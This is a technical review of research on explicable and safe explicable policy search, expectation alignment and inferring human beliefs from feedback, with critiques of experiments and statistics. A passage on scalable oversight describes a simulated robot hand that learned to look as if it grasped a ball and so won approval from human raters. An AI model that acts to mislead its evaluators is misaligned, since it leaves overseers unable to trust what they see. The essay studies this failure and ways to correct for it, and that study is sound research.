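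Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), designed the method for a different purpose. A person watches an agent learn and labels its actions "right" or "wrong". The program assumes that she knows the right answer and that each label is correct with a fixed probability C. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

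With C at 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this is 0.94. The method multiplies the policy it derives from the labels by the one the agent has learned from its own rewards. Both policies are evidence about which action is best, and multiplication is the optimal way to combine independent pieces of evidence. In tests on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, where a program supplied the labels, the method usually matched or beat ways of converting the labels into rewards, even when many of the labels were wrong.

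However, these errors tended to cancel out because they were random, whereas a false belief produces the same error every time. If an observer who distrusts ice labels the icy road "wrong" five times, the formula with C at 0.8 gives a 0.1 per cent chance that the road is right. The observer in D3 does not know the right answer, and the agent has to weigh her expectation against the task reward, which is a separate aim.

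Gong and Zhang also simplified the method by replacing the labels with a policy trained on comparisons. Their version therefore has no C, which in the original determines how much the person's opinion counts. They say in the main paper that the product in their example is 50 to 50 whatever the value of λ, but concede in the supplement that policy shaping could "arguably" use a similar weight. It could, for example by taking the square root of the observer's probabilities before multiplying, which changes the result to 25 to 75 in favour of the action with more task reward.

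In a single choice, the best EPS policy is also a product, the observer's probability times exp(r/λ), rescaled. A policy trained by SAC alone is proportional to exp(r/temperature), so multiplying it by the observer's policy gives the best EPS policy with λ equal to SAC's temperature. The two methods therefore differ mainly in tasks with more than one step.

In such tasks, the coin toss is only part of the explanation. The two policies also disagree at the start of D4, where SAC favours ice and the observer expects sand, yet policy shaping did well there. The trouble in D3 probably comes later. Once the robot is on the sand in D4, both policies continue to the goal. In D3, the SAC policy would presumably turn back towards the ice while the other continued, so a robot following their product wavers between the two directions in the place where it gets stuck. Neither policy accounts for this,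 because each was trained as if it alone would control the robot. EPS trains one policy on the combined reward, so the value of turning onto the sand already includes whatever the agent will do there.

### The explicability scores

Gong and Zhang report an explicability score for every method on each of the four tasks, and EPS has the highest score on all of them. They say they used their own definition, under which no score can be above zero, but most of the reported scores are around 90. The table shows the scores, with the difference from the average return in brackets.

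| Method | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS | 94.87 (−0.66) | 92.10 (−1.97) | 94.72 (−2.08) | 92.17 (−0.20) |
| SAC | 92.57 (−4.89) | 91.00 (−4.65) | 91.88 (−2.59) | 90.77 (−2.50) |
| Comparison-only | 73.01 (−1.50) | 20.94 (−2.34) | −50.79 (−0.03) | 26.49 (−0.03) |
| Policy shaping | 89.17 (−4.74) | 90.66 (−4.89) | −181.46 (−2.70) | 90.11 (0.00) |

Each of the 16 scores is equal to its return or at most 4.89 below it, although the returns range from −179 to 97. The standard deviations are also similar. For comparison-only learning in D3, for example, they are 56.49 for the return and 56.44 for the score. The formula in the paper includes an unspecified constant, but it would raise all the scores by the same amount, so it could not make them rise and fall with the returns.

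Most likely, the reported figure is the return plus the explicability score, and the score is the difference in brackets. This is an inference that Gong and Zhang do not confirm. If it is right, the column measures roughly what EPS tries to maximise, with λ at 1. EPS's first place in every task would then be evidence that it optimises its own objective well, but not necessarily that its behaviour is the most expected.

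On this reading, the ranking by explicability alone changes. EPS still leads in D1 and D2, but comparison-only learning leads in D3, and EPS comes third in D4, 0.2 behind the leader. The D3 result would be consistent with the design of EPS, which is supposed to give up explicability there for the sake of the task, while comparison-only learning ignores the task and makes no such trade-off. The comparison with SAC also looks better for EPS. In D1, a difference of −4.89 means that SAC's typical run is about 130 times less likely in the observer's model than in reality, while for EPS the factor is about 2. If the column includes λ times the score instead, the factors are smaller, but the order within each task stays the same as long as every method has the same λ.

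Gong and Zhang thought SAC scored well because they had not made the observer's beliefs much noisier than the truth. The inference is also consistent with this explanation, since it puts the shortfall at less than 5 over a whole run.

Two results are puzzling. The observer in D3 thinks the robot can cope with sand, so a robot stuck in it should surprise her at every step, but comparison-only learning gets an almost perfect −0.03. Perhaps the agent lost its points by wandering before it reached the sand. In D4, policy shaping has a difference of exactly zero, but its standard deviation is 14.79 for the return and 16.63 for the score, so whatever Gong and Zhang added must have varied from run to run. Some runs may have raised the average and others lowered it.

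Gong's dissertation does not resolve this, because its table of explicability scores is identical to its table of returns, presumably through a copying error. For now, the routes are better evidence than the scores for the claim that EPS moves towards what the observer expects.

### A braking car on a sleety road

Gong and Zhang used a highway simulator for the test with people. A self-driving car follows another car in the same lane at the same speed until the car in front suddenly slows down. The self-driving car can accelerate, brake, do nothing, steer left or steer right. Braking works well on a dry road but not on a sleety one, where changing lanes is the most efficient response.

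Gong and Zhang expected people to misjudge how a car brakes on sleet because of availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind. Most driving happens in ordinary conditions, so people may picture the car braking as it would on a dry road.

Fifteen people on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in the training phase, a 20-minute task that paid 1 dollar. One failed a check that involved a collision. Participants first rated the importance of four aspects of driving on a scale of 1 to 5. Distance to the car in front had the highest average rating (4.57), followed by keeping to the lane (3.78), average speed (3.42) and speed relative to neighbouring cars (3.28). These averages became the weights of the engineered reward, so the "designer's" reward in this study came from the participants.

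Gong and Zhang then showed the participants how the car brakes in ordinary conditions, told them it was now driving on a sleety day, and asked which of several clips matched their expectations. Twelve of the 14 valid participants chose a clip in which the car slowed down effectively.

This shows that most participants had a false belief about the simulated car, which is enough for the experiment. It is weaker evidence of availability bias in driving, because they had just watched the car brake well and may have taken that as information about the car. No group skipped the demonstration, and Gong and Zhang do not report how many clips people chose from.

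Real drivers do adjust to bad weather, though perhaps not enough. *Parameter calibration method for car-following models under snowy weather conditions* (2026) puts average speeds in snow 15 to 30 per cent below those on dry roads and the typical gap between cars at 2.5 to 4 seconds, up from 1.5 to 2. But friction falls from 0.7–0.8 to 0.1–0.3. With friction of 0.75 on a dry road and 0.2 on snow, a car going 30 per cent slower still needs about 1.8 times its usual braking distance. So a driver can know that the road is slippery and still expect too much of the brakes. (The figures are for snow, and some of the slowing may be due to poor visibility.)

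The 14 participants next compared pairs of clips and generally favoured braking over steering. Gong and Zhang used the answers to train EPS and comparison-only learning, but they do not report how many comparisons they collected.

On the sleety road, SAC steered into the other lane at once. The comparison-only agent braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. EPS, with λ at 2.0, braked first and then changed lanes. Gong and Zhang showed these drives to new participants, told them the road was sleety and asked for ratings from 1 to 10.

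| Agent | Average rating (standard deviation) | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| EPS | 7.6 (2.4) | 11.0 |
| SAC | 5.0 (2.3) | 11.9 |
| Comparison-only | 5.9 (2.2) | 9.6 |

EPS earned about 8 per cent less return than SAC and received the best ratings. This looks like a sensible compromise that neither of the other agents achieved. Gong and Zhang also call EPS safe, but they give little evidence for this. Although they say the comparison-only agent was more likely to collide, they report no collision rates for any agent.

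### Eleven raters

Gong and Zhang recruited 15 people for the ratings and obtained 11 valid responses. Gong reports 15 valid responses, but the statistics fit 11, since they refer to 33 ratings across three agents.

A one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have the same average, gave F(2, 30) = 3.665 and p = 0.037. The choice of agent accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The test shows only that the three averages are probably not all equal. Gong and Zhang report no tests of individual pairs, so their claim that people liked EPS best is based on the order of the averages.

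A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that EPS beat SAC (p of about 0.01, or 0.04 after correction for three tests). Its lead over comparison-only learning could well be due to chance (p of about 0.09 even without correction). This matters because the comparison-only agent drove too close to the car in front.

The test also treats the 33 ratings as if they came from 33 people, although each person rated all three agents. Some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, and a test that compared each person's ratings with one another would remove this variation. If ratings from the same person were moderately correlated, EPS's lead over comparison-only learning might become significant, but checking this would require the individual ratings.

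For their statistical checks, Gong and Zhang cite *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020), a study of how researchers in human-robot interaction analyse rating scales. They followed part of its advice by testing whether the ratings were roughly normal and equally spread. But Schrum and colleagues also recommend using at least four questions to measure anything as complex as trust, and advise against running statistical tests on a single question. They also recommend correcting for multiple tests and reporting effect sizes. The driving study has one question and reports neither corrections nor effect sizes. Such shortcomings were common among the 110 papers that Schrum and colleagues reviewed, of which only three had both designed their scales and tested them properly.

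A larger sample would not show whether the ratings measure how expected the driving was, because people gave each drive only an overall score. A rater might have expected the car to brake and stay in its lane, been surprised when it changed lanes, and still given EPS a high rating because it avoided a crash. In the navigation tasks the observer was a program, so neither experiment includes a person's judgement of how expected an EPS agent's behaviour is.

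Gong and Zhang see the low ratings for SAC as further evidence of a false belief. They argue that the importance ratings favour steering at once, so raters who disliked it must have overestimated the brakes. But only the training group answered the question about braking, and raters may instead have disliked the sudden swerve because it is dangerous on a real slippery road, where the tyres can lose their sideways grip. According to the supplement, the simulated cars follow a kinematic bicycle model, a simple description of steering that assumes the wheels do not slip sideways. Unless Gong and Zhang changed this for the sleety road, steering was safer in the simulator than it would be in reality, and the raters' only mistake may have been to expect the simulator to behave like a real road.

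According to the paper, people in training picked the segment that was more expected, but according to its supplement, they picked the behaviour they preferred. If the supplement is right, u_H measures what people like, and the high ratings show that new people share those tastes. That would be a reasonable result for learning from preferences, but it would not test explicability.

The two accounts also differ on how the pairs were chosen. The paper says that the program selected them, while the supplement says that Gong and Zhang picked them by hand to cover situations such as braking and steering at once. Gong makes both claims, a page apart. If the researchers picked the pairs by hand, the study did not test the program's method of choosing questions, and their idea of which behaviours mattered influenced what the car learned.

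## Safe explicable policy search: limits on risk and lost performance

An observer who does not see a hazard will expect the agent to act as if it were not there. In explicable policy search (EPS), only the engineered reward keeps the agent from acting that way, and a large enough reconciliation weight λ overrides that reward.

Hanni and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must merge onto a busy highway. Its designers want it to save energy, so its best plan is to slow down and wait for a large gap. The user wants to arrive sooner and expects it to merge as fast as it can, perhaps without realising how little room there is. A minimum-distance rule would keep the car away from other vehicles but still let it accelerate and brake hard to get into small gaps. Hanni and colleagues would rather have it speed up and slow down gently until a larger gap comes along. The car therefore needs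 one limit on danger and another on lost performance. The performance limit also helps when an observer understands the danger but is too cautious, since a car that met her expectations would be safe but slow.

### A bound on lost return

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, began with a single limit. Their method works only with a finite set of states and actions, and someone has to supply the observer's model as well as the agent's. They assume that she is rational, so the more reward a policy would earn in her model, the more she expects it. The agent maximises

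return in the observer's model

subject to: return in the agent's model ≥ δ × best possible return in the agent's model

The designer chooses δ, a value above 0 and at most 1. The condition must hold from every state, and therefore at every step of a run.

In one test, a robot walks along the edge of a cliff to a goal. The robot never slips off, but the observer thinks it might. The shortest path earns 94 points and the longest detour earns 90, so Hanni and colleagues suggest setting δ to 90/94, or about 0.96, which permits any detour. If the robot could slip and a fall meant a return of −100, the same bound would also permit a 2 per cent chance of falling, which would lower the average return from 94 to about 90. The bound depends only on average return, so it does not distinguish a long walk from a small chance of disaster that lowers the return by the same amount.

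A physical robot that fetched a napkin for a dining table showed a similar effect. The person expected it to put the napkin next to her plate, but a vase of water was in the way of its arm. With δ at 0.85, the robot drove closer to her and reached the plate from there. With δ at 0.80, it moved the vase aside first, despite a 5 per cent chance, under its model, of tipping the vase over.

The bound also fails when returns are negative. If the best possible return is −10, a δ of 0.9 requires a return of at least −9, which no policy can reach.

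There can be several best policies, because one may suit the observer better from one state and another from a different state. An exact search finds all of them. It starts from the agent's own best policy, replaces one action at a time with one that is no better for the agent, and abandons a branch when the return from any state falls below the bound. On a grid of 20 squares with δ at 0.90, it examined about 149,000 policies in 90 minutes and found three best policies. A greedy search, which accepts only changes that are at least as good in the observer's model, found one of the three in about a second. Hanni and colleagues offer a proof that the greedy search always ends at one of the best policies, but the proof considers only one change at a time. It does not cover cases where two changes together improve a policy, even though one alone would break the bound and the other alone would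 make the policy less expected.

In a third test, the agent had to leave a cave while avoiding a monster that moves towards it. Its own best policy collected two coins close to the monster, while the observer expected it to keep away and collect only one. With δ at 0.90, the chosen policy took a longer route that collected both coins while keeping the agent farther from the monster. That extra distance may partly reflect the researchers' choice, because the exact search found 197 best policies and they picked the one that kept the agent farthest from the monster on average. The greedy search involved no such choice, and its policy also kept the agent away from the monster for most of the route.

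The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so Hanni and colleagues had to use a crude fix for the cave. They grouped its 2,116 states into 15 clusters and made the agent act the same way throughout each cluster.

### Limits in place of weights

Safe explicable policy search (SEPS) works with continuous states and does not need the observer's model. It uses the surrogate reward u_H instead, and evaluates it under the true dynamics, so the search involves only one set of dynamics. The agent maximises

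expected total u_H

subject to: expected task return ≥ d₀, and expected cost ≤ dᵢ for each type of cost

A cost measures something dangerous, such as time spent in a hazardous area, and is separate from the task reward. The designer can therefore allow a long detour without also allowing a small chance of disaster.

In the following invented example, an agent chooses among three policies. The last three columns give the task return plus λ times the surrogate reward, which is roughly what EPS maximises, ignoring its entropy terms.

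| Policy | Task return | Surrogate reward | Cost | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 13 | 19 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 12 | 21 |

Suppose the designer requires a task return of at least 6 and a cost of at most 2.5. C breaks both limits, and B has more surrogate reward than A, so the agent chooses B. The weighted sum selects A when λ is below 0.75, B when it is between 0.75 and 1.33, and C when it is higher. A designer who sets λ to 2 therefore gets C, with no warning that it is unsafe. Subtracting a penalty for the cost would help, but the penalty needs its own weight, and according to Hanni and colleagues, earlier experiments with such penalties were highly sensitive to this weight.

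Limits also make the scale of u_H irrelevant. If the program doubled every value of u_H, the weighted sum with λ at 1 would switch from B to C, but the limits would still select B. This is an advantage because comparisons leave the scale uncertain and EPS normalises it anyway. A constant error in u_H at every step can still do harm, but if the task reward penalises delay, d₀ caps how much time the agent can waste.

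The designer still has to choose the limits, and a minimum return of 8 would have selected A. But d₀ is in points of task reward and d₁ is in units of cost, so a designer can explain what each limit means before training starts, which is much harder to do for λ = 2.

### How the policy changes

Hanni and colleagues train the policy with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. CPO improves a policy in small steps. Let x be the change in the parameters of the policy network, and let R and C be the current policy's task return and cost. With one type of cost, each step solves

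maximise g·x

subject to: R + b₀·x ≥ d₀, C + b₁·x ≤ d₁, and ½ xᵀHx ≤ ε

The gradients g, b₀ and b₁ describe how fast the surrogate reward, the task return and the cost rise as the parameters change. These are straight-line predictions, which are reliable only near the current policy. The last condition therefore keeps the new policy within a small KL divergence of the old one. H describes how quickly that divergence grows, and ε is the largest amount allowed. The solution is

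x = (1/μ) × H⁻¹ (g + ν₀b₀ − ν₁b₁)

μ sets the length of the step, while ν₀ and ν₁ adjust its direction to keep the return and cost within their limits. Suppose that the current policy has a return of 7 and a cost of 2.3, and that the return must be at least 6 and the cost at most 2.5. The step that would raise the surrogate reward most is predicted to lower the return to 6.5 and raise the cost to 2.7. The predicted return is still above its minimum, so ν₀ is zero. The predicted cost is above its maximum, so the program raises ν₁ until the predicted cost is exactly 2.5.

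The part in brackets is the gradient of a weighted sum, namely the surrogate reward plus ν₀ times the task return minus ν₁ times the cost. SEPS therefore still uses weights, but the program calculates them from the limits at every step, so nobody has to guess them in advance.

The original CPO has a practical formula for only one limit, and SEPS needs at least two. Hanni and colleagues derive the solution for two limits by considering four cases: neither limit affects the step, only the return limit does, only the cost limit does, or both do. They also tried a general-purpose optimisation program, but it failed to find solutions in a reasonable time. The matrix H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it has 100 million entries even for a small network with 10,000 parameters.

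The predictions are approximate, so a step can land on a policy that breaks a limit. The program then ignores the surrogate reward for a while and takes a recovery step. If the cost is too high, this step is

x = −(1/φ) × H⁻¹ b₁

where φ again sets the length. It moves the policy in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. The published formula uses the same minus sign when the task return is too low, but b₀ points towards a higher return, so a minus sign would lower the return even further. This is probably a slip in the notation, but anyone who programs SEPS from the paper needs to reverse the sign in that case.

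If the policy breaks both limits, the program combines the two recovery steps. The steps could largely cancel each other out if the changes that make the agent safer also make it worse at the task. Hanni and colleagues mention correcting one violation at a time as an alternative.

One reason for choosing CPO is that it is meant to keep the agent safe during training as well as afterwards. But the limits only partly protect the agent during training, because an untrained policy may break them from the start and the agent must encounter some hazards to estimate the risk they pose.

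### What dropping the entropy terms changes

EPS adds policy entropy and environment entropy to u_H. Hanni and colleagues leave both out of SEPS for simplicity, because combining them with a learned u_H would require further weights. They say that the agent now maximises the probability of the most expected trajectory it can produce. More exactly, it maximises the average log probability that the observer gives to its trajectories.

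Without policy entropy, the agent no longer copies the observer's uncertainty, which may well be an improvement. If the observer expects the drone to pass a tower on the left 70 per cent of the time, the drone would always go left under SEPS, since log 0.7 is higher than log 0.3.

The loss of environment entropy is a bigger problem. Suppose the observer gives a drone a 60 per cent chance of taking a gusty valley and a 40 per cent chance of taking a calm one. She knows that the wind in the gusty valley is equally likely to push the drone to either side. The average u_H is log 0.6 + log 0.5, or −1.20, for the gusty valley and log 0.4, or −0.92, for the calm one. SEPS therefore chooses the calm valley, although she thinks the gusty one is more likely. In EPS, the environment entropy would add 0.69 to the gusty valley's figure and reverse the order. SEPS thus penalises noise even where the observer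 expects it, but it avoids the opposite fault of EPS, in which an entropy bonus that is too large relative to u_H can attract the agent to noise.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot arm

Hanni and colleagues tested SEPS on two simulated tasks from the Safety-Gym collection. In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The observer doesn't know these areas are dangerous, but she thinks some boxes along the way are fragile and expects the robot to avoid them. The task reward depends only on progress towards the goal, and a separate cost covers the hazards.

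| Agent | What it maximises | Behaviour in PointGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Task reward | Takes the shortest path and pushes a box aside |
| Observer only | Surrogate reward | Avoids the boxes but enters hazardous areas |
| EPS, λ = 2 | Task reward + λ × surrogate reward | Avoids the boxes but enters hazardous areas |
| SEPS | Surrogate reward within limits | Reaches the goal and avoids both |

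This shows that SEPS can satisfy both an observer and a safety limit. The comparison with EPS is rather one-sided, because only SEPS received information about the hazards. An EPS agent might also have avoided them if its engineered reward had penalised them, as Gong and Zhang penalised pits.

Hanni and colleagues also write that SEPS beat the other agents on both task reward and surrogate reward. Limits can only rule policies out, so no policy that obeys them can earn more surrogate reward than the best policy without limits. The observer-only agent therefore presumably earned less surrogate reward than it could have. The researchers trained the other three agents with a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which may explain this shortfall and some of the differences between the agents.

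PointButton provides a fairer comparison. The robot has to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles, and can earn extra reward by pressing two buttons on the way. It loses reward when it moves away from the goal. The observer agrees about the obstacles but expects the robot to press both buttons before it reaches the goal. The limits were d₀ = 0 for the task return and d₁ = 2.5 for the cost of collisions.

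Hanni and colleagues compared SEPS with two variants trained with CPO under the same safety limit but with no minimum task return. The first pressed both buttons, as the observer expected, but earned a poor task return. In place of the minimum, the second maximised a weighted sum of the surrogate and task rewards, with a weight of 3. It pressed only the nearer button and wandered on the way. SEPS pressed the nearer button without wandering. All three avoided the obstacles.

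The minimum return therefore made SEPS less explicable here, as a limit on lost performance is meant to do when the observer expects inefficient behaviour. A low enough d₀ would have allowed pressing both buttons. The evidence against weights is weaker, because the paper reports the weighted variant at only one setting, and another setting might have done as well as SEPS.

The 2025 paper averages three training runs per method in each simulated task, and a later version averages eight. With eight runs, one lucky run is less likely to explain the result, but both versions present the returns as curves, so the size of the differences between methods is hard to judge.

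The last experiment used a UR5, an industrial robot arm, to set a table. The robot could put a cup anywhere on the table, but the user expected the robot to put it close to him, and a glass stood in the way.

- The task-only robot put the cup down beside the glass, away from the user.
- The observer-only robot reached towards the user and knocked the glass over. (The researchers had replaced it with an empty plastic bottle.)
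- The robot with a weighted sum and a safety limit lifted the glass out of the way before it delivered the cup.
- The SEPS robot gently pushed the glass aside and then delivered the cup, which took fewer movements.

The experiment used preset object positions and calibrated movements. It shows that the method can be applied to a simple table-setting task, but not that it can control an arm in a continuous space.

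In all three experiments, Hanni and colleagues assumed the surrogate reward rather than learning it from people. In PointButton, for example, it was the task reward without the penalty for moving away from the goal. They report no ratings from observers and leave a study with human participants to future work. Without one, we can't know whether people would expect the robot arm to push a full glass or lift it carefully, and someone at the table might find the push more alarming.

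A learned u_H would also be less accurate than an assumed one. The limits would still restrict the cost and the lost return, since neither depends on u_H, but within those limits the agent would favour any behaviour that the network mistakenly scored highly.

### Safe only on average

The limits apply to averages over many runs, and Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that single runs can still be unsafe. In the example with three policies, suppose the agent can choose at random between B and C before each run. If it uses C one time in eight, its average return is 6.5, its average cost is 2.5 and its average surrogate reward is 6.375. This satisfies both limits and is more explicable than always using B, but one run in eight has a cost of 6. Limiting the average may be good enough for a robot that occasionally brushes against a box, but it probably isn't for a car joining a highway.

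Safe explicable planning was stricter in that its bound had to hold from every state. SEPS measures its averages from the usual starting states, so good results on easy runs can offset bad ones on hard runs. Hanni and colleagues suggest adding a shield, which stops the agent from taking unsafe actions, or replacing the average with another measure of risk.

It can also be impossible to meet all the limits at once. In heavy traffic, a car might be unable to merge while keeping a safe distance and using little enough energy. The designer would then have to relax the minimum task return, which Hanni and colleagues describe as challenging. The designer could first train an agent on only the task reward and the safety limits to find out what return is achievable, then set d₀ somewhat below it, but this would require an extra round of training.

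It is also unclear how well the method handles more than two limits. Each limit may or may not affect a given step, so three limits produce eight cases and five produce 32. A delivery robot could easily need five, with separate limits for collisions, spills, noise and battery use, plus a minimum task return.

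## What human judgements cannot reveal about beliefs and wishes

Bounds on cost and lost return limit the damage an observer's mistake can do, but they don't show whether she has made one. GeReL and PrefBias are designed to detect such mistakes by inferring her beliefs and wishes together from her feedback. There are good reasons to doubt that feedback alone is enough to do this.

### Two switches

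*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing after that. A supervisor wants the robot to end up safe, but she thinks the left switch is the safe one, when it is the right.

Suppose she has to write a reward for each press. No reward she would accept produces the outcome she wants. The robot ends up safe if right earns more, but she would never accept this reward because in her model pressing right leads to the unsafe state. If left earns more, the robot presses left and ends up in the unsafe state.

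To state this formally, Mechergui and Sreedharan define an expectation as a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. It consists of a set of states, a relation such as "equal to" or "greater than", and a number between 0 and 1. The supervisor has two expectations: the frequency of the unsafe state must equal 0, and the frequency of the safe state must be greater than 0. (An expectation here is something she requires of the robot. In work on explicability, it is what she thinks the robot will do.)

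A reward is acceptable to her if every policy she thinks the robot might choose under it meets her expectations in her own model. It is misspecified if some policy that is optimal under it in the true model violates one of those expectations. By Theorem 1, there are cases in which every acceptable reward is misspecified, and the example of the two switches proves this.

The proof works only because the reward depends on the press. In this version of the problem, the robot earns reward for taking an action in a state, and it takes no actions in the end states, so the supervisor can't reward it for reaching one. If she could offer one point for reaching the safe state, she would expect the robot to press left, but it would press right and reach the state she wanted. The example is mainly a warning about rewarding the means instead of the end, which people often do, as Mechergui and Sreedharan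 point out. Comparisons carry a similar risk, since a clip of one or two seconds may show the press but not the result.

### Asking which states matter

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the robot should look for the expectations behind a reward, because those expectations still apply when the supervisor is wrong about the world. Their algorithm covers two kinds of expectation, states to avoid and states to visit. They assume that the program has the supervisor's reward and her model of the world, and that she expects optimal behaviour.

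1. In her model, the program lists every state that no optimal policy visits. Any state that she wants the robot to avoid must be on this list, or she would have rejected the reward.
2. It also lists every state that all optimal policies visit. Any state that she wants the robot to visit must be on this second list.
3. In the true model, it looks for a policy that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second.
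4. If there is no such policy, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict, for example "Do I need to avoid this state?" If she says yes, the requirement becomes fixed, and if she says no, the program drops it. It then returns to the third step.

Each search is a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the frequencies x(s, a) with which the robot takes action a in state s, where later visits count for less. For every state s they must satisfy

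sum over a of x(s, a) = start(s) + γ × sum over s′, a′ of x(s′, a′) × T(s|s′, a′)

Here start(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, and γ is the discount factor. The equation means that the robot acts in a state exactly as often as it arrives there.

To test whether a state belongs on the first list, the program fixes the total reward at its maximum and adds a bonus for visiting the state. If the visit frequency is still zero, no optimal policy visits the state. For the second list, the program bans the state and checks whether the maximum is still achievable. In the third step, each requirement gets a variable that measures how badly the policy breaks it, and the program minimises the sum of these variables. For states to visit, the published constraint requires only that the frequency plus this variable be at least zero, which is always true, so a working version needs a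 small positive minimum.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world with 9 to 144 squares. It asked 1.4 to 14.25 questions on average, depending on the task, and took less than four minutes. They compared it with a simplified form of inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence of a single true reward. That method violated 0.9 to 6 expectations on average, but it could not ask questions. An older method that does ask questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

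A program answered the questions, always correctly. A real supervisor could probably answer many of them too, because she doesn't need to understand the switches to say that the robot must avoid the unsafe state. The bigger problem is that the algorithm needs her model of the world as an input. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning that model with methods such as GeReL, but this raises the original difficulty again.

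### The ball that looked grasped

In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged its attempts from video and sometimes approved because they thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. As a result, the robot learned the wrong behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such feedback as a judgement of what the person believed had happened. If someone approved because she thought the hand was holding the ball, her approval shows that she values grasping.

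The false belief here is about what happened in the clip, whereas the observers in explicable policy search (EPS) are wrong about the dynamics, but the inference problem is much the same.

Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of feature strengths, because they think it unrealistic that people form probabilities over whole sequences of states. A feature is something that the person cares about, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, and she attaches a value to each one. Then

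true return = sum over features of actual strength × value

feedback = sum over features of believed strength × value

In an invented example, the two features are "holding the ball" and "close to the ball". Their actual strengths in the misleading clip are 0 and 1, but the person believes both are 1 and rates the clip 5. A learner that uses the actual strengths infers that being close is worth 5, while one that uses the strengths she believes infers only that the two values add up to 5. Suppose she then sees a clip from the side, in which the hand is clearly close to the ball but not holding it, and rates it 1. The second learner can now infer that being close is worth 1 and holding the ball is worth 4, so the misleading clip deserved a 1.

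Lang and Forré prove that this works whenever the actual strengths in every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the believed strengths in the clips that the person has judged, because the same weighted sum of her ratings then gives the true return. Otherwise, some changes to her values may alter the true return of some trajectory but leave all her ratings the same, so her feedback can't rule them out.

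In one example, a person rates four blocks of code and doesn't notice that one has a security flaw. Because she believes none of them has a flaw, her ratings would be the same whether she hated flaws or loved them. A learner could even conclude that she likes them. Adding a fifth block with a flaw she does notice solves this problem. If she rates a sound block 2 and a similar block with an obvious flaw −8, a flaw is worth −10 to her. The learner can then correct her rating of the block whose flaw she missed, even though she never discovers her mistake. Her beliefs don't have to be right, but they have to vary enough between blocks, and the learner has to know what they are.

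That last condition is very demanding. Lang and Forré relax it by allowing a richer model that can represent everything the true one can. However, a richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity, and their proposal to build one from the internal features of large AI models is untested. They also note that a trivial model always fits. Its only feature is "goodness", and the person's belief is how much goodness she sees in each clip. This model can explain every rating but is useless, because we would already need to know the answer to know how much goodness a trajectory really contains.

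### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. Even a learner that knows exactly what she would do in every state can't work out both, because any reward fits her behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

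Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not exclude such planners, because three absurd explanations are among the simplest.

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- Her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

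Some unrealistic explanations of a person's behaviour need little more information than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation also has to describe her biases in detail, for example why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the realistic explanation more complex, but they don't prove it. They show that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even distinguish what she wants from what she wants to avoid.

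Gong and Zhang reply that the theorem applies only when the reasoning process is unknown. GeReL assumes that the person derives a noisily rational policy from her reward and her belief, then rates behaviour by how well it matches that policy. This assumption excludes a planner that ignores the reward, so the reply is correct to that extent. But the planner in the theorem covers everything that leads from reward to behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the causes of irrational behaviour. The planner therefore includes the person's beliefs, which GeReL leaves open.

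The example of the two switches shows that this is enough to bring the problem back. Suppose that the supervisor gives high ratings to pressing left. She may want the safe state and have the switches confused, or she may want the unsafe state and know which switch leads there. Left looks better to her by the same amount in both cases, so a noisily rational supervisor would give the same ratings. Collecting more ratings would not help GeReL tell the two cases apart, so it would have to rely on its prior. A prior that people are usually right about the world, like the one in PrefBias, would favour the conclusion that she wants the unsafe state.

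A larger task gives the learner more information, but also more unknowns to estimate. On Gong and Zhang's grid of 49 squares, even unlimited ratings could reveal only the expected policy, which has three free probabilities per square, or 147 in total. GeReL fits 196 belief distributions and the reward to this information. Many combinations of beliefs and rewards must fit equally well, so GeReL's good results on the grid presumably depend partly on its starting assumptions.

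The reply therefore amounts to an assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and observation cannot establish them. Zhang seems to accept this in more recent work with Shaheen and colleagues, where they cite the theorem and write that feedback alone is often not enough to tell a false belief from an unusual wish.

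### Learning biases from data

If the learner needs assumptions about how people reason, it could perhaps learn them from people's behaviour in other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids. Some demonstrators were short-sighted or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Others overestimated or underestimated how likely a move was to have its usual result.

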